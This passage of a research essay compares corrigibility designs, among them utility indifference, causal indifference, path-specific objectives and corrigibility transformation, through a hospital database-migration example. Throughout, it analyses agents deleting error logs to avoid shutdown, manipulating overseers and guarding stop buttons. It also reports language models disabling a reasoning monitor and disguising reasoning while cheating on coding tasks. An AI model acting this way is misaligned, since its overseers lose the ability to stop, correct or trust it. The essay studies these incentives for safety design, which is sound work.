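Utility indifference, a technique of Armstrong's that Soares and colleagues analysed, pays the agent enough compensation that shutdown costs it nothing. Let *T* be the utility of the task and *S* a utility function that rewards shutting down properly. The agent takes an action *a*, and then someone either presses the shutdown button or doesn't. If nobody presses it, the agent gets *T*. If someone does, it gets *S* + *f(a)*, where

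*f(a) = E[T | not pressed, a] − E[S | pressed, a]*

and *E* stands for an expected value. In the hospital, suppose that finishing the migration is worth 100 and shutting down properly is worth 0. The compensation is then 100, so the agent expects 100 whether or not the reviewer stops it. If deleting the error log takes effort worth 1, the agent expects 99 either way and leaves the log alone. The deletion would lower the chance of a stop from 10% to 2%, but neither number enters the calculation.

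The formula still assumes a value for that chance. Soares and colleagues prove that, until the agent sees whether someone has pressed the button, it acts exactly as if it were maximising *T* and believed that nobody would press it. The assumed chance is therefore zero, which causes two problems.

The agent doesn't prepare for shutdown. Suppose it is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site and could make the machines halt safely when someone presses the button. It won't do this if it loses any task utility, however low machines that keep running score on *S*.

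The agent also gains by arranging its own shutdown after bad luck. In an example from Soares and colleagues, a coin toss is worth 10 if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 on average. The agent could instead build an arm that presses the shutdown button after tails. The formula values this plan at 10, because if the button is not pressed, the coin must have landed heads.

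### A stop order from outside

Soares and colleagues thought that some form of counterfactual reasoning might solve the coin problem. Causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, uses it. As Carey and Everitt describe the method, the agent plans for a world in which a stop order arrives and a world in which none does, and ignores any effect it might have on which of them is real. If *p* is the assumed chance of an order, the agent maximises

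*(1 − p) × E[T | do(no order)] + p × E[S | do(order)]*

Here "do" marks an event set directly in the model, regardless of its usual causes. The arm no longer helps, because the coin is equally likely to land heads in both worlds. The agent also has a reason to make its machinery stoppable, since it now plans for a world where the order arrives.

The assumed chance *p* partly serves as a baseline, and the candidates for its value are the same as before. Suppose the agent can prepare a clean handover, which takes effort worth 1 and saves 20 if the reviewer stops the agent tonight. It can also start a two-night job that loses 3 tonight and gains 6 tomorrow if the agent is still running.

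| Assumed chance of a stop | Where the number comes from | Prepares the handover? | Starts the two-night job? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Nights when the agent deletes the log | No | Yes |
| 10% | Ordinary work | Yes | Yes |
| 60% | Silence | Yes | No |
| 80% | An informed reviewer | Yes | No |

A bad choice does less harm here than in a constraint. With silence as the baseline, a one-sided constraint forbade all ordinary work. With *p* at 60%, the agent merely avoids jobs that pay off later, and it still gains nothing by changing the reviewer's mind. (Carey and Everitt's version gives the two worlds equal weight and subtracts a large penalty if the agent fails to shut down when ordered. The size of the penalty then determines how much the agent gives up to be ready.)

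The drawback is that the agent has to plan with a probability it may know is wrong. On the night of the fault, it might correctly predict an 80% chance of a stop, plan as if the chance were 10%, and begin a database switchover that it will probably have to abandon.

Both kinds of indifference also ignore influence that comes as a by-product. In an example from Carey and Everitt, manipulating a person earns the agent extra reward and may keep the person from requesting a shutdown they would prefer. Under either method, the agent manipulates the person and then obeys whatever they ask. The person's average utility is −1/4, worse than if the agent had shut down.

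### Blocking the route through the overseer

Causal indifference is a special case of a more general method described in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022). The paper uses "delicate" for parts of the world that are easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for. A person's political beliefs are one example, and a reviewer's opinion of an agent could be another. The agent receives credit only for effects that do not pass through the delicate part. To calculate the credit, a designer simulates the agent's action but holds the delicate part at the value it would have had under a default action.

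The definition therefore includes a baseline. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate this "natural" value:

- **Policy baseline:** Predict how the delicate part would develop if a trustworthy policy were acting. They consider this the most principled option, and it amounts to using a reference policy.
- **State baseline:** Use a rule for how the delicate part usually changes, such as the reviewer's normal pattern of growing trust.
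- **Fixed state:** Assume that it stays as it is, or as it was at the start.

They tested the fixed state in a small game in which the agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1. The short path earns 10, but a person stands in the way, and the agent can push them into the river. A standard agent pushes the person and collects 10, while the path-specific agent takes the long path. When the researchers made the path-specific agent act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person by accident and then deliberately took the short path.

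Farquhar and colleagues often want this flexibility, since the person might have fallen in for some other reason. For shutdown, this flexibility brings back the stepwise baseline's problem with the alert filter. If the agent accidentally misleads its reviewer on Monday, it can exploit the mistake on Tuesday.

In a second experiment, simulated recommender systems chose articles for users whose preferences counted as delicate. All three estimates slowed the drift in users' preferences by similar amounts, with the policy baseline slightly ahead. None meaningfully reduced accuracy, so the choice of baseline mattered little in this simulation. Preferences drifted even when the articles were random, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw.

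The method thus depends on a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call stability, which means that the delicate part must withstand unintended influence. They consider stability hard to prove, and a hospital reviewer might not meet this condition. If the fastest way to copy records leaves no error log, a path-specific agent will use it for its speed, and the reviewer will still lose the evidence. A designer also cannot measure path-specific effects over more than one step through experiments alone, and so needs a simulator or further assumptions.

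### Two subagents with vetoes

In another design, the agent consists of two subagents. One pursues the task and plans as if nobody will press the button, while the other pursues a proper shutdown and plans as if someone certainly will. Each can veto any action, and after a veto the agent takes a default action.

Each subagent is certain about the button's state, so both accept a bet that gives full control to whichever turns out to be right. Neither sees any benefit in tampering with the button, since both treat its state as settled. Until the bet is resolved, the agent does only what both subagents rate at least as highly as the default, so the shutdown subagent would normally veto a helper program that ignored stop orders.

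The default action is a baseline, and how to choose it remains an open problem. Doing nothing is the obvious candidate, but then the shutdown subagent will veto everything unless it can gain from some other action. And when doing nothing is dangerous, as it is during the database switchover, almost any plan looks better, so the vetoes provide little protection.

The designer also has to choose each subagent's bargaining power, which affects how much the agent prepares for shutdown, as *p* did in causal indifference. Neither subagent has a reason to keep the button working or to protect the people who might press it.

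### The causal stop button

A related design sets the wishes of simulated people during training. In half of the scenarios, they want to press the stop button whatever the agent does, and the agent earns reward if they succeed and it shuts down. In the other half, nobody wants to press it, and the agent earns reward for its task. The agent is supposed to learn that its reward depends on people's wishes and that it cannot change those wishes. By splitting the scenarios evenly, this design also assumes a chance of shutdown.

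The main objection is that a capable agent might detect the artificial wishes. It could test for them by behaving alarmingly and watching whether anyone reacts. In training, its behaviour would not affect whether people wanted to stop it. Outside training, real people would react, and since the agent never encountered this in training, the training guarantees nothing about what it does next. It might conclude that neither reward applies yet and guard its stop button in the meantime.

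Training on other tasks may reward a general habit of working out what is going on, and the agent could apply that habit here. Similarly, people invented condoms using abilities that had evolved for other reasons. This is a problem for the reply that the agent is never rewarded for checking because people's wishes are artificial in every training scenario.

### Indifference to how long the agent runs

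Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes changing what the agent has preferences about. POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", where a trajectory is the whole course of events up to shutdown and its length is how long the agent stays on. The agent can prefer a good week to a bad week, but it has no preference between a week and a month, even if one improves slightly. People have similar gaps in their preferences. Someone torn between two careers usually stays torn if one salary rises by a dollar.

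Thornley proves that POST, together with other conditions, leads the agent to maximise expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. The table applies this result to deleting the error log, with invented values for the agent's work.

| Conduct | Value if stopped tonight | Value if it finishes | Chance of a stop | Ordinary expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the log alone | 10 | 30 | 10% | 28.0 |
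| Deletes the log | 9 | 29 | 2% | 28.6 |

An ordinary agent deletes the log because 28.6 is more than 28. Thornley's agent leaves the log alone because it compares 10 with 9 and 30 with 29, and neither comparison requires anyone to predict the reviewer's decision.

The two-night job is harder to decide because it loses 3 if the reviewer stops the agent tonight and gains 3 otherwise, so neither choice is better at both lengths. To decide, the agent must give the lengths weights that do not depend on its own conduct, and those weights are again an assumed chance of a stop.

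*Corrigibility Transformation* also objects that such an agent treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown order as a certainty. When the agent plans a month of work, it assumes it will run for the whole month, even if that would require the order to fail.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained agents with a reward that falls when an agent keeps choosing trajectories of the same length. In the gridworlds, the agents collect coins and can extend the game by moving onto a button. Their usefulness score compares the coins they collect with the most they could have collected in a game of that length. Their neutrality score is highest when they are equally likely to choose each available length. According to Thorstad, the agents came close to the maximum on both.

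With two possible lengths, an agent that prolongs the game half the time therefore gets a perfect neutrality score. Designers want a stronger form of neutrality from a deployed agent. A post about the study, *Towards shutdownable agents*, defines neutrality as never sacrificing anything to shift probability between lengths. Even this version gives the agent no reason to leave the error log alone if deleting it requires no sacrifice.

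### A free way to refuse

The method in *Corrigibility Transformation* first lets the agent refuse shutdown orders and other changes to its goal without losing any reward, so it has no reason to put effort into preventing them. If the agent accepts, the method gives it the reward it would have received for refusing, plus a bonus.

Suppose the hospital agent could earn 100 by working normally and refusing any order, or 95 by first taking time to disable the reviewer's stop command. With a bonus of 1, working normally and accepting orders earns 101, and disabling the command earns at most 96. The agent receives the reward as soon as it chooses and ignores later rewards, so it loses nothing by being stopped.

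In the gridworld with two shutdown tiles, this method usually produced the intended behaviour, while the alternatives almost never did. One alternative forced the agent to accept orders, which gives it a reason to press the button that prevents them. Another added a reward for being shut down, which gives the agent a reason to trigger shutdowns.

A further experiment gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. The models knew that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When free to disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time, but the rate fell to 1% when their instructions described the transformed goal. Attempts to disguise their reasoning also fell, from 17% to 0.1%. They still tried to cheat about 92% of the time. The method removes an agent's reason to avoid shutdown but doesn't change the rest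 of its goal.

Refusal is the baseline here. It is easier to work with than most other baselines because the agent can do it, and estimating its value doesn't require predicting whether the reviewer would order a stop. But the hospital would have to build a way for the agent to refuse shutdown, then rely on training to make sure the agent never used it.

*Corrigibility Transformation* acknowledges two gaps. The method does not discourage an agent from preventing orders when doing so has no downside for the agent, so designers have to make sure that every way of preventing them has some downside. An agent may also prevent shutdown as a side effect of its work. For this, the paper points to research on cautious agents, including AUP, which needs a baseline of its own.

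### A reason to inform the reviewer

The table shows what takes the baseline's place in each design.

| Design | What replaces the baseline | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | An assumed zero chance of shutdown | The agent doesn't prepare for shutdown and seeks it after bad luck |
| Causal indifference | An assumed chance of a stop order | The agent plans with a chance it may know is wrong |
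| Path-specific objectives | A default action and the overseers' "natural" state | Influence as a side effect remains |
| Two subagents | A default action and a division of bargaining power | A dangerous default makes the vetoes useless |
| Causal stop button | An even split between training scenarios | The training may not carry over to real people |
| Thornley's agents | Fixed weights for different lengths, when no option is best at all of them | The agent ignores how likely an order is to work |
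| Corrigibility transformation | The value of refusing | The agent must be able to refuse |

Thornley's design comes closest to removing the baseline, because it needs no replacement for the baseline when one option is best at every length. The other designs still use a baseline, but they put it where a mistake usually does less damage than in a constraint.

None of these approaches gives the agent a reason to tell the reviewer about the fault. Carey and Everitt make this criticism of causal indifference, and *Corrigibility Transformation* lets the agent's original goal determine whether it reports the fault. If the effort of writing the report reduces the agent's utility by 1 and the report earns nothing, an agent that is indifferent to the reviewer's decision will not write it.

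The hospital could reward honesty as part of the task reward, and a much smaller reward would be enough if the agent were indifferent to being stopped. An ordinary agent that gets 100 for finishing the migration loses 70 on average by reporting the fault, because the report raises the chance of a stop from 10% to 80%. Writing the report also takes effort worth 1, so the agent would need a reward of more than 71. An indifferent agent loses only the effort, so a reward of 2 would be enough. The hospital would still need something like the informed-overseer baseline to decide which facts earn the reward.
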